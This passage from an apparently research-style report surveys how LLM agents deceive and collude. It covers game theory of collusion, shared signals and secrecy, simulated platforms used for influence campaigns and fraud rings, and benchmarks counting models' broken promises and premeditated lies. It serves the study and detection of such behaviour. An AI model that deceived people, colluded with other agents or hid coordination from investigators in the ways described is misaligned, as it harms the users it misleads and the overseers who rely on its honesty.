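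The threat works only if each agent can recognise its partner and remember what the partner did, and if neither knows which round is the last. In a known final round, neither agent can punish the other later, so both undercut. Since both will undercut in the final round anyway, the threat also fails in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A researcher who writes "you will play ten rounds" into the prompt therefore changes the prediction, even if the payoffs are the same.

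Partners also can't always tell whether they have been cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel under uncertain demand. A member whose sales drop doesn't know whether a partner secretly cut its price or demand fell. To add this to the example, let *q* be the chance that an honest round looks suspicious, and *d* the chance that a round with real cheating does. The agents punish any suspicious round by undercutting forever.

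Let *X* be the value of the pact to a member, over and above what it would get from permanent undercutting. Keeping the price high earns 2 more than mutual undercutting this round, and the pact survives with probability 1 − *q*, so *X* = 2 + δ(1 − *q*)*X*. Cheating earns 4 more this round, and the pact survives with probability 1 − *d*, so it is worth 4 + δ(1 − *d*)*X*. Keeping the price high is at least as good when

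δ ≥ 1/(1 + *d* − 2*q*)

With perfect monitoring (*d* = 1, *q* = 0), the requirement is 0.5 again. If partners notice 90% of cheating and wrongly suspect it in 10% of honest rounds, the requirement rises to 0.59. If *d* is no more than twice *q*, the pact fails no matter how patient the agents are.

Permanent punishment is also wasteful, because with *q* at 10%, bad luck alone ends the pact after ten rounds on average. Green and Porter's cartel instead fights a price war for a limited time and then returns to high prices. These wars happen even though nobody has cheated, because the threat deters cheating only if members carry it out. An investigator who sees prices collapse for a month therefore can't conclude that the sellers had been competing all along.

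These conditions matter much less when one operator runs every agent and gives them all the same goal. Unlike rival companies' pricing agents, a fraudster's accounts have no separate profits to compete for, so they don't need a threat to keep them cooperating.

### Shared signals and side deals

*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) uses a three-player game to show how much a shared secret can be worth. Each player chooses heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two pennies and the others lose one each. If everyone tosses a separate coin, all three match a quarter of the time, and players 1 and 2 each lose half a penny per round on average. If those two secretly share one toss, all three match half the time, and players 1 and 2 break even. Their gain of half a penny each comes entirely from player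 3. If player 3 could see the toss, he would choose the opposite face and win every round.

Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a joint plan at random and privately recommends an action to each player. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying alone. A signal that both agents see can replace the mediator. For example, they could use the date, or a word in the platform's daily announcement, to decide which false story to tell that day. Hiding the partners' posts from each other, as in the test for coordination described earlier, would not break this link. To break it, the researcher would have to show each agent a different date or announcement.

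Agents can also produce a shared signal by talking. In another of Moreno and Wooders's examples, two firms consider entering a market with room for one. If both enter, each loses 2. If only one enters, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. When each firm decides by tossing its own coin, it loses 1/2 on average. The firms can reduce this loss if each first announces "enter" with probability 3/4. If exactly one announces "enter", they follow their announcements, and otherwise they toss coins as before. The average loss falls to 5/16. Two fraudulent agents deciding which of them should approach a victim have much the same problem and could solve it the same way.

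When agents can talk, a group of them may gain by changing strategies together even if none would gain by changing alone. An agreement to do so can upset an ordinary Nash equilibrium. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) studies players who can discuss anything beforehand but can't make binding commitments. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group of players has a self-enforcing side deal that would make them all better off. A side deal is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it would want to break it by a further self-enforcing deal of its own.

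In the blender game with two reviewers, the honest equilibrium fails this test because the reviewers can agree to lie and get 3 each instead of 2. Mutual lying is the coalition-proof outcome. An evaluator who checks only whether a single agent would benefit from lying will approve the honest equilibrium, even though the two agents could abandon it after one exchange of messages.

In a single round of the pricing game, by contrast, both agents undercut and get 1. Both would prefer the 3 they could each get by keeping prices high, but each would break that deal to get 5 by undercutting the other. The deal therefore isn't self-enforcing, and mutual undercutting remains the outcome. Moreno and Wooders make this point with a game of the same kind, and also show that some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

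Side deals can break up a conspiracy too. Suppose that three reviewers each earn 3 from faked praise. The site ignores a lone accuser, who loses the commission and gets nothing, but it pays 4 each to two reviewers who jointly expose the third. The conspiracy is an equilibrium because no member gains by accusing the others alone. It isn't coalition-proof, though, because any two members would gain by agreeing to expose the third, and neither would then back out. The same reward would give two honest reviewers earning 2 each an even stronger incentive to accuse an innocent colleague. Unless the site checks accusations before paying for them, it may replace faked praise with false accusations.

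### Secrecy and size

If each member of a group leaks the secret with probability 0.01, independently of the others, a group of *n* keeps it with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 0.90 for ten members, about 0.50 for 69 and 0.37 for a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration, since a real leak rate would depend on the model, the prompt and who is asking. Whatever the rate, each extra member makes a leak more likely, so a group does best with no more members than it needs to convince its target. A buyer who starts out 20% confident, doesn't suspect collusion and acts at 85% confidence needs five claims, so a sixth member would only add risk.

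Only members who know the secret can disclose it. In the experiments with true fragments, a few agents planned the campaign and the other accounts published what they received. Adding more of these accounts doesn't add anyone who could disclose the plan, although their behaviour may still give it away.

Independence is a reasonable first guess for human conspirators and a poor one for copies of one model. If every copy has the same prompt and would react to a question in the same way, they either all leak or all keep quiet, and the group's secrecy is 0.99 at any size. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that half of all models never leak, while copies of the other half each leak with probability 0.02. An agent picked at random still leaks 1% of the time, but the chance of keeping the secret changes:

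| Members | Independent leaks | Unknown disposition shared by all copies | Identical reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.99 |

So the reassurance that large conspiracies fail is considerably weaker for groups built on one model. But the correlation also helps an investigator. If the copies react identically, she can ask one copy a hundred different questions instead of asking a hundred copies the same question. If each question has an independent 1% chance of drawing out the secret, the group's chance of keeping it falls to 0.37 again, and a question that works on one copy will work on the rest. If she can reproduce the group's prompt and memory, she may be able to do this on her own copy without alerting the group.

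### Do language models play by these rules?

Much of this theory assumes that players choose whatever gives them the highest payoff, and language models don't reliably do so. When Shi let nine models break public promises in simple games, the models missed some lies that would have benefited them and told some that left them worse off. In most cases where a model broke a promise, its reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed.

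The objection affects the discount factor and the coalition test most, because they depend on agents noticing what benefits them and acting on it. The corroboration figures assume that the buyer weighs evidence correctly, but their only assumption about the colluders is that they always make the claim. The leak calculation doesn't involve motives.

Even there, game theory can be used to measure models' behavior without describing how they choose. Shi uses it this way, comparing the number of lies told with the number of opportunities each game offers. Two of the games, splitting a restaurant bill and paying into a common fund, offer no lie that benefits the liar without harming the group. A raw lying rate would make a model look restrained for not telling such lies in these games, even though it had no chance to.

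Comparing agents' behaviour with the theory's prediction can also help show whether they respond to incentives. Suppose two pricing agents keep prices high when the chance of another round is 0.8 and stop when it drops to 0.3. They appear to respond to incentives, so a regulator could probably disrupt their coordination by changing those incentives. If they also keep prices high at 0.3, something else is responsible, perhaps a habit of cooperating learned in training, and changing the payoffs may achieve little. Selection could bring behaviour closer to the prediction. If companies keep whichever pricing agent earned the most last quarter, the surviving agents will come to resemble payoff maximisers even though none of them calculates payoffs.

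A game-theoretic benchmark is useful only if its payoffs reflect what the agents act to achieve. A model trained to be helpful may behave as though it valued pleasing the other agent, which the payoff table leaves out. An analyst could make almost any behaviour look rational by adding payoffs after seeing the runs, so she needs to set them beforehand.

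## How a simulated society is built

To simulate a social platform, researchers combine a database of users and posts, a program that selects the posts each user sees, and a language model that chooses each user's next action. Some design choices in these parts affect how easily a few agents can deceive the rest.

### From a small town to a million accounts

In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 agents, which is best known for a Valentine's Day party. They gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a party at her café, and another, Maria, a crush on an agent called Klaus, but scripted nothing else. Isabella invited people, Maria helped decorate and asked Klaus to come, and five agents turned up. An account that left out Isabella's starting intention would make the agents look more spontaneous than they were. Accounts of agents that deceive together can mislead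 in the same way if they leave out the intentions researchers gave the agents.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library modelled on tabletop role-playing games. An agent describes what it wants to do in ordinary English, and a special agent called the Game Master decides what happens. The Game Master also tracks quantities such as money and can block a payment that an agent can't afford. One of the library's examples is a small-town election in which an agent runs a smear campaign against a candidate. Agents can therefore attempt any trick they can describe, but a language model decides whether it works.

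Social platforms have fixed buttons and ranking formulas, so ordinary code can do most of the Game Master's job. *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulator of X and Reddit that works this way. The simulator, also called OASIS, can run up to a million agents, and several studies of group deception use it.

Yang and colleagues tested OASIS on 198 real cases from two collections of Twitter rumours, giving the agents the profiles, follow lists and past posts of the actual users. The number of users reached over time matched the real figures with an error of about 30%, but the chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. The team also used Reddit comments to repeat an earlier experiment on herd behaviour, in which researchers gave some comments a single upvote or downvote at the start. Human readers tended to offset the initial downvote, while the agents tended to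 go along with it. It may therefore be harder in OASIS than on a real platform to spread a rumour through long chains of reposts, and easier to bury an opponent's comment with downvotes. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model, and newer models may behave differently.

### Who the agents are and what they remember

The simplest way to populate a simulation is to invent the agents. For their misinformation and online-shopping experiments, Ren and colleagues created 900 ordinary and 100 malicious agents, drawing each agent's gender, age and scores on five standard personality traits at random. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, did the same with 100 ordinary agents and 10 fraudsters. For its largest populations, OASIS draws age, personality and profession independently of one another, so it could produce a 19-year-old senior judge.

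Other researchers start from real people. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) based 40 ordinary agents on Twitter users from the 2020 US election, half of whom shared the politics of the simulated campaign. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) criticises invented personas and random networks, and instead takes personas from surveys and censuses, and friendships from real network data. But the survey respondents are not the people in the network, so the software has to assign them to places in it, and the link between a person's opinions and friends is still an assumption.

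Even a realistic population may drift towards the "average persona" once the simulation starts, as Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues warn in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2026).

Memory lets the agents change over time. Park and colleagues added a step called reflection, in which the model draws general conclusions from recent memories. The software triggers it when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. In one test, an agent named Klaus was asked whom he would like to spend an hour with. When he had only a log of events, he chose his dormitory neighbour, whom he ran into most often. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

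Ren and colleagues used reflection to help their malicious agents improve. After acting, an agent reviews how its posts performed, writes down what it has learned and shares this with the group. If one agent discovers that cautious wording gets past moderators, its partners can then learn this too. A researcher who gives this ability only to the deceivers may overestimate the harm, because the deceivers will learn faster than their victims.

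### Who sees what, and when

On most platforms, a user sees posts from accounts that the user follows and others that a recommendation system picks. The version of OASIS that imitates X ranks posts from followed accounts by their likes. It chooses other posts by how well they match the user's interests, how new they are and how many followers the author has. The Reddit version gives each post a "hot score":

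*h* = log₁₀(max(|*u* − *d*|, 1)) + sign(*u* − *d*) × (*t* − *t*₀)/45,000

Here *u* and *d* are the upvotes and downvotes, *t* is the time of posting in seconds, and *t*₀ is a fixed date in 2005. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, multiplying a post's net votes by ten raises its score as much as posting it 12.5 hours later. If ten colluding accounts upvote a post with one net vote, its score rises by log₁₀(11) = 1.04, the equivalent of posting it 13 hours later. The same ten votes on a post with 1,000 net votes are equivalent to about three minutes. Early downvotes can have an even larger effect. Two of them take a post from +1 to −1, which reverses the sign of the large time term and drops the post below everything with a positive score. The ranking formula therefore gives a small group that votes early a lot of influence, regardless of how capable its agents are.

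The activation schedule determines when each agent acts. For each agent, OASIS stores the probability of being active in each hour of the day. Activating only some agents at a time also saves computing power. In a run with a million ordinary users, Yang and colleagues set the probability to 0.01 per time step, so only about 10,000 acted at each step. The run still occupied 24 high-end graphics processors for up to a week. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some actions in OASIS don't require a call to a language model.

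Ren and colleagues set the probability of an agent being active to 0.02, so on average only two of their 100 malicious agents were active at a time. In the version with a leader, the leader sent instructions to whichever agents were active. Low activity helps the deceivers blend in, but it gives them few chances to act at the same time.

A researcher can also make tacit coordination easier by changing when agents act. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of Concordia in which agents can act simultaneously, in turns or at any time. If the two blender reviewers act simultaneously, each has to guess what the other will write, but if they take turns, the second can read the first review and back it up.

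### What the agents can do, and how researchers score it

Agents in OASIS can take 21 actions, including following, muting, searching and doing nothing. Researchers often shorten the list. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) allows only liking, commenting, reposting and following, with a fixed pool of posts. This is enough to study how users react to content, but no agent can publish a new post to start a rumour.

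The fraud study by Ren and colleagues needed a longer list, because scammers usually find their victims in public and ask for money in private. The team added private messages between any two agents. Fraudsters can use them to plan together or to manipulate a victim, and victims can use them to warn their friends. A simulation without the warnings would probably exaggerate how much a fraud ring can steal.

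Researchers can also intervene during a run, for example by banning accounts. In one test, Ren and colleagues put a warning on every post by a malicious agent from the halfway point of the run. They could label these posts accurately because they had made those agents malicious themselves. Real moderators could not be as accurate, so the test gives an upper limit on what warnings might achieve.

Several outcomes could count as success for the deceivers. The fraud study measures the share of private conversations that end in a payment and the share of ordinary agents who lose money. If fraudsters talk to ten of 100 ordinary agents and six pay, the first figure is 60% and the second is 6%. Orlando and colleagues measure coordination separately from impact, so a group could score high on coordination even if everyone else ignores it. They measure coordination by how often the campaign's accounts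 interact with one another and repost the same material, and impact partly by how many ordinary agents adopt the campaign's hashtag.

Opinions expressed in text are harder to count than payments or hashtags, so researchers often measure them with an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores what agents wrote. Yang and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o-mini compare agents' opinions before and after a discussion and pick the more extreme one.

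### A campaign in ten phases

The most complete example is *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which simulates influence campaigns, also known as information operations. It builds on OASIS and adds three kinds of actor. Civilians are the ordinary users whose beliefs the researchers measure. Operators run the campaign's public accounts. A manager, which has no public account, reviews the campaign's progress and sends the operators private instructions.

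| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Operators study the population without posting |
| Narrative design | The manager and operators draft storylines |
| Infrastructure | Operators establish their accounts with harmless activity |
| Content production | Operators publish the first campaign posts |
| Laundering | Operators relay or cite material already in circulation |
| Integration | Operators bring the material into civilians' conversations |
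| Amplification | Operators keep posting, replying and sharing |
| Absorption | Operators step back while civilians still come across the posts |
| Adaptation | The manager revises its guidance or returns to an earlier phase |
| Evaluation | The software calculates the results |

The software starts a new phase when certain conditions are met, such as a minimum number of posts or a minimum reach. Within a phase, each active operator sees a limited part of the platform and any guidance from the manager. A language model chooses one permitted action, and a separate model call writes any text the action needs. The software checks the action against the rules before carrying it out.

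Suppose the campaign aims to reduce trust in public institutions, and an operator writes that a ministry buried a damning report. The post can affect a civilian only after it becomes visible to them through the follow network, a search or a recommendation. If the civilian encounters it, the software can record an exposure. An LLM judge then compares the post with a written definition of the belief and scores the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, as well as the judge's own confidence. A formula uses these scores to update the civilian's trust, which is a number between 0 and 10.

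### The update rule

Olejnik and colleagues calculate the change in a belief as a product of seven numbers:

change = persuasiveness × source trust × update weight × repetition weight × construct rate × direction × judge confidence

Persuasiveness, direction and confidence come from the judge's reading. Source trust is the civilian's trust in whoever posted the message, and the update weight is a setting for that civilian. "Construct" is the term for a measured belief, so the construct rate controls how quickly this particular belief changes. With illustrative values in the same order, and −1 for a post that attacks institutions, one exposure gives

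0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.12

A civilian's trust of 6.00 falls to 5.88. If a change would take trust below 0 or above 10, the software sets it to 0 or 10, respectively.

The repetition weight makes a post less effective each time the same civilian sees it. The weight equals ρⁿ after *n* earlier exposures, where ρ is a decay factor, but it can't fall below a set minimum. If ρ is 0.5 and the minimum is 0.1, ten exposures to this post reduce trust by 0.30 in total. Ten differently worded posts with the same scores reduce it by 1.20, because the software counts each as new.

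The formula therefore gives a large advantage to a group that rewords one claim across many accounts. It has no term for how many other accounts have made the same claim. A buyer who suspects collusion, like the one in the corroboration example, would become less convinced after the fourth witness agreed with the others, but these civilians' beliefs keep moving in the same direction.

More generally, the rule assumes that posts persuade. Nobody asks the civilian agents whether a post convinced them. If a relevant post meets the rule's conditions, a formula moves the agent's belief in the direction the judge assigned. The experiment can therefore measure how many civilians a campaign reaches and how the judge scores its posts, but not whether such posts change minds. Halving the construct rate would roughly halve the measured effect, and that rate wasn't set from observations of real people.

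Olejnik and colleagues state these assumptions openly, which is better than leaving them inside a language model, because other researchers can change them and run the simulation again. But a formally careful environment can lead readers to trust results from a model of behaviour that nobody has validated, which Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing".

Olejnik and colleagues stress that the judge's scores are not ground truth, and they have not yet calibrated them against human ratings. The judge also isn't fully separate from the campaign it measures. The model that drafts the storylines works from the belief the judge will score, and the manager receives reports of how civilians' scores are changing. Real campaigners can't read their audience's beliefs so directly. The operators may therefore become good at shifting the judge's scores, whether or not their posts would persuade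 anyone else.

### The matched baseline and the results

Beliefs in the simulation can drift even without a campaign, since civilians also post and read. To allow for this, Olejnik and colleagues pair each active run with a matched baseline, a run with the same civilians and rules but no operators or manager. They call the campaign's effect directional lift:

lift = *q* × [(active end − active start) − (baseline end − baseline start)]

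Each term is an average over all civilians. The factor *q* is 1 if the campaign tries to raise the belief and −1 if it tries to lower it, so a positive lift always means success for the campaign. If trust falls from 5.0 to 4.5 in the active run and from 5.0 to 4.9 in the baseline, the lift is −1 × [−0.5 − (−0.1)] = 0.4.

The main experiments used 13 matched pairs for each of two designs, with 10,000 civilians in every run and 1,000 operators in the active ones. All of them ran on the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B. In one design, the campaign promoted two beliefs at once and achieved a lift of 0.130 on trust in Russia and 0.132 on approval of eating insects. In the other, the campaign attacked trust in public institutions and achieved a lift of 0.336, which is about 3% of the scale, or less than three updates of the size in the worked example.

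All three results were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The test correctly treats each pair of runs as one observation, because civilians in the same run influence one another. If the campaign made no difference, the chance of all 13 pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 in 8,192. The test shows that the simulator produces the effect reliably, but not whether the update rule is realistic.

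These results don't show that trust is easier to destroy than to build, because the two designs also differed in their topics and in the number of goals the operators had to pursue. In the institutions runs, about 90% of the exposures that the software processed changed a civilian's number, compared with 29% for insects and 34% for Russia. The judge may have found more posts relevant because public institutions are such a broad topic. Olejnik and colleagues interpret the two designs separately and write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness."

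Olejnik, the lead author, goes further in a blog post, *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation*, claiming that AI systems can now operate a whole information campaign. The runs support a claim about capability, since the agents carried out every phase on a simulated platform without anyone choosing their individual actions. However, the researchers had chosen the target and direction beforehand, and the software supplied the phases and the permitted actions. The runs also don't show how such a campaign would affect real people.

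Comparison with the baseline also can't show how much the coordination contributed, because the active runs add 1,000 accounts, a shared goal and a manager all at once. Any of these could account for part of the lift. A third set of runs with the same operators and goal, but without the manager or any other shared guidance, would help separate their effects.

### Is coordination built in?

Orlando and colleagues observe that earlier simulations of collusion usually specified the coordination in advance. To see how much coordination agents would develop themselves, they ran one campaign with ten operators under three conditions. In the first, the operators shared only a goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held a private discussion every five time steps. Each operator proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent merged these into a ranked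 list of five. The table compares these conditions with the fraud study and IO Factory.

| Set-up | What the researchers supply | What they leave to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common goal | The goal and a hashtag | Finding partners and helping them |
| Known teammates | The same, plus the partners' identities | Whether and how to help |
| Joint planning | The same, plus regular private discussions | The strategy |
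| Fraud ring | The goal, private messages and a way to recognise partners' posts | Whether to cooperate, and how |
| IO Factory | The goal, the phases and a manager | Storylines, individual actions and wording |

Results from further down the table are weaker evidence that agents would organise themselves. For example, coordinated posting in IO Factory scored the maximum of 1.000 in both designs, which is unsurprising when a manager directs the operators. In the common-goal condition, ten copies of one model may act alike without coordinating, so a researcher would still need to run the earlier test of hiding the operators from one another.

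In every row, the prompt also includes an instruction to run a covert campaign or commit fraud, so the deception is instructed even where the coordination emerges on its own. To test whether both would arise unprompted, a researcher would have to give each agent an ordinary goal and its own earnings, and leave out the list of partners and the private channel. The agents could then coordinate only by watching one another, as sellers can when they see one another's prices.

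## Broken promises and price-fixing in games with stated payoffs

Before any model plays a game with stated payoffs, a researcher can list every opportunity to gain by lying, and can later compare the number of lies with the number of opportunities. This isn't possible on a simulated social network, where nobody knows in advance what an agent might write or how much it would gain. The drawback of games with stated payoffs is that the lies are very simple. In most of the experiments below, an agent lies by announcing one of a few possible moves and then making a different one.

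### Counting lies against opportunities

Suppose three fishermen share a lake, and each chooses to catch between 0 and 5 fish. If the total is above 9, the fish population collapses and everyone gets nothing. Otherwise, each keeps what he caught. Before fishing, each announces how many he plans to catch, but the announcements aren't binding.

The first fisherman has announced 2 fish and the other two have announced 4 each. If they all keep their word, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. If the first catches only 1 fish, he breaks his promise but saves the lake and keeps the fish. If he catches none, he saves the lake for the other two but gets nothing. Catching more than 2 makes no difference, since the lake collapses anyway.

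*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of list for every possible set of announcements in six games. Three fishermen with six options each can make 216 combinations of announcements, but only 56 are distinct, because it doesn't matter which fisherman announced what. For each set, a program calculated how every possible broken promise would affect the liar and the group. The researchers then had nine models choose a move in each situation and sorted the broken promises into four types.

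| Type of broken promise | Liar's payoff | Group's outcome | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Rises | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | 19.3% |

Models differ widely from the average, so the gap between the first two rows doesn't show that they all hold back when a lie would hurt others. In one game, players contribute tokens to a common fund, which grows by half before they share it equally. GPT-5 told a selfish lie at every opportunity in this game, while the small model Qwen3-30B never did.

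Across all the games, the models broke 56.6% of their promises. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing which promises a player could gain by breaking. GPT-5 broke 50% of its promises in a game about splitting a restaurant bill and 83% in the common-fund game, but the higher rate does not show that it was more dishonest in the second, because it behaved in both games as though it had made no promise. In the restaurant game, each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others order. A player that cares only about its payoff will break every promise to order the cheap dish and keep every promise to order the expensive one, for a rate of 50%. In the common-fund game, a contributed token returns at most half a token to the contributor, so the same player contributes nothing. It breaks any promise to give 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 tokens and keeps only a promise to give 0,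 for a rate of 83%.

Shi and colleagues used a separate model to rate 20,428 explanations that models gave when they broke promises, and about half didn't mention the promise. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 19% for Qwen3-235B. However, the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and some providers filter the reasoning that users can see, so an omission doesn't prove that the model ignored the promise. In one published example, a model describes keeping its promise to catch 0 fish as optimal, but its recorded action is to catch 5.

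It is also doubtful whether these broken promises deceived anybody. The researchers assigned the promises, and the model learned from the prompt what it had supposedly announced. The other players existed only as a line of text describing their announcements, so nobody could form a false belief. The researchers also instructed the model to maximise its payout and gave it no reason to value a promise. The results are good evidence that many models disregard an assigned promise when the payoffs favour doing so, but they provide no evidence about joint deception because only one agent acted in each case.

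### Plans, announcements and actions

In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Agents Lie*, an overlapping team put five agents in the same game and let them write their own announcements. Each group played ten rounds, and each round had four steps:

1. Each agent writes a private plan, which states its intended action, what it will say in public and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce their actions one after another, and each sees the earlier announcements.
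3. Each agent chooses its actual action in private.
4. The agents see what everyone did and rate how far they trust each of the others, from 1 to 5. These ratings go into the next round's planning prompt.

The researchers call a broken announcement premeditated if it already differed from the agent's private plan when the agent made it. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. The table gives the results for groups in which all five agents ran on the same model. Each cell shows the share of announcements that agents broke, followed in brackets by the share of those broken announcements that were premeditated.

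| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant (diners split the bill equally) | 97% (over 99%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (over 99%) |
| Bar (going pays only if fewer than half go) | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
| Lake (collapses if the total catch is too high) | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Volunteer (one must bear a cost or all lose) | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
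| Common fund (others share what you pay in) | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest link (lowest effort sets the reward) | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

In the combinations with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the deviations were already in the agents' private plans, compared with about 79% across the whole table. The main exception is GPT-5.2 in the volunteer game, where agents seem to have changed their minds after hearing what the others would do. No model was consistently honest or dishonest.

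Planned lies aren't always selfish. In the restaurant game, everyone earns 3 if all five diners order the cheap dish, and 2 if all order the expensive one. The GPT agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. The Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 on average. In the bar game, the Llama agents nearly always said they would go and then stayed at home, so the bar was empty and they earned almost nothing.

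These false announcements probably fooled few of the other agents. Trust ratings in the restaurant game averaged 1.17 among GPT agents and 1.07 among Llama agents, on a scale where 1 means that the other agent "will definitely defect/lie". Since the Llama agents reversed their announcements 98% of the time, an agent that noticed this pattern could have predicted their orders almost perfectly. This is close to Sobel's case in which senders always lie and receivers know how to interpret the messages.

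A fall in lying can also mislead evaluators, because agents may become more honest without cooperating more. Claude agents in the restaurant game broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second, but their payoff stayed at about 2.00 because they kept ordering the expensive dish and started announcing it. In the common-fund game, their broken announcements fell from 100% to 8% over the ten rounds while their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so they became more honest and more cooperative. GPT agents also became more honest in that game, but ended up contributing almost nothing.

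Groups that mixed models came closest to joint deception. In the restaurant game, when one Llama agent played with four GPT agents and announced first, it earned 0.82 on average and the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the majority announced it, while the others ordered the expensive dish whatever had been announced. Llama then paid a fifth of the bill, which the others' orders had raised.

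Four agents that each follow their own payoff will exploit the fifth without any coordination, even though they appear to be ganging up on it. Ordering the expensive dish gives a diner an extra 3.8 whatever the others do (5 more in enjoyment, less 1.2 for its share of the extra cost). The four agents' announcements might still be coordinated, because a later speaker can hear an earlier one say "cheap" and back it up. To check this, a researcher could hide the earlier announcements from the majority agents and see whether they still make the same false promise, though copies of one model might do so even without coordinating.

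The exploitation also depends on the make-up of the group, and Llama agents do not always lose to agents from other companies. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. When two Llama agents played with three Claude agents, the Llama agents again did much worse than the majority. Shi and colleagues warn against using any of their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

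### When agents can keep quiet

The planning step may have encouraged some of the premeditation it measured. The prompt had separate questions about what each agent planned to do and what it would say in public, which might have given agents the idea of saying one thing and doing another if they hadn't already thought of it. The announcement also had to name an action, so an agent that wanted to hide its intentions couldn't do so by staying silent.

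In the 2026 workshop paper *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues examined whether the earlier premeditation came from the agents or from the protocol. They placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulated settlement, where the agents gathered resources and could write messages in their own words. The prompts described the agents' goals as part of a story and didn't mention deception or strategy. The experiment produced 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round.

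Agents with aligned goals sent deceptive messages more often than agents with conflicting goals (28.65% of messages compared with 21.65%). In groups with mixed goals, the rate was 19.31%. Competitive agents sent fewer deceptive messages partly because they tended to stop talking and hoard their resources, which left them few chances to send false messages. Silent hoarding may still harm the other agents more than a false message would.

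Competitive agents also planned more of their deception than aligned agents did. About four in five of their deceptive rounds were premeditated (a ratio of 4.01 to 1), compared with about one in five among aligned agents (1 to 4.23). Premeditation persisted when the researchers stopped mentioning strategy, but it took a different form. Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message because the agents had planned to withhold something, so labelling only the messages would have missed most of the planned deception.

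The figure of 28.65% for aligned agents may include some careless reporting. Agents that share a goal usually have little to gain by misleading one another, and most of the deception in these groups was unplanned. For example, an agent that wrongly tells its partners there is plenty of food has deceived them, in the sense used here, only if it stood to gain from their mistake. But agents made up facts two to seven times as often in late rounds as in early ones, as the settlement's resources ran down. That increase is harder to explain by carelessness alone, although a shortage might also make the agents' situation more confusing.

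*When Agents Lie* provides good evidence that models required to make an announcement often write down a plan to announce one thing and do another. The settlement experiment suggests that models mostly stay silent instead when they can. Neither result isolates the effect of the protocol, because the model, the game, the goals and the form of communication all differed between the two experiments. For a cleaner test, researchers could keep the restaurant game and the model, add the option of making no announcement, and leave the question about public statements out of half of the planning prompts.

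The settlement experiment doesn't show joint deception either, even though some agents shared a goal. Agents that mislead one another work against their shared goal. Joint deception would require at least two of them to mislead someone else together, which is particularly hard to detect when they do it by staying silent. If two agents both fail to mention a food store, they may have agreed to hide it, or each may have decided separately to keep it for later. A researcher could distinguish these cases by revealing the store to only one agent, or by preventing each from seeing what the other has disclosed.

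### Empty threats and votes for sale

The games so far allow one kind of lie, about the speaker's own next move. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer game, in which 20 GPT-5-mini agents build up industry and military forces and can attack neighbours to seize their industry. The agents also draw on a shared biosphere, and they all lose if it runs out. In some versions, agents can declare whom they will attack next turn.

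The researchers compared about 18,700 declarations with what the agents then did. They found that 44% of declarations were false when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% were false when it explicitly permitted lying. Most false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked someone else instead. Only about 0.4% to 2% were backstabs, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked.

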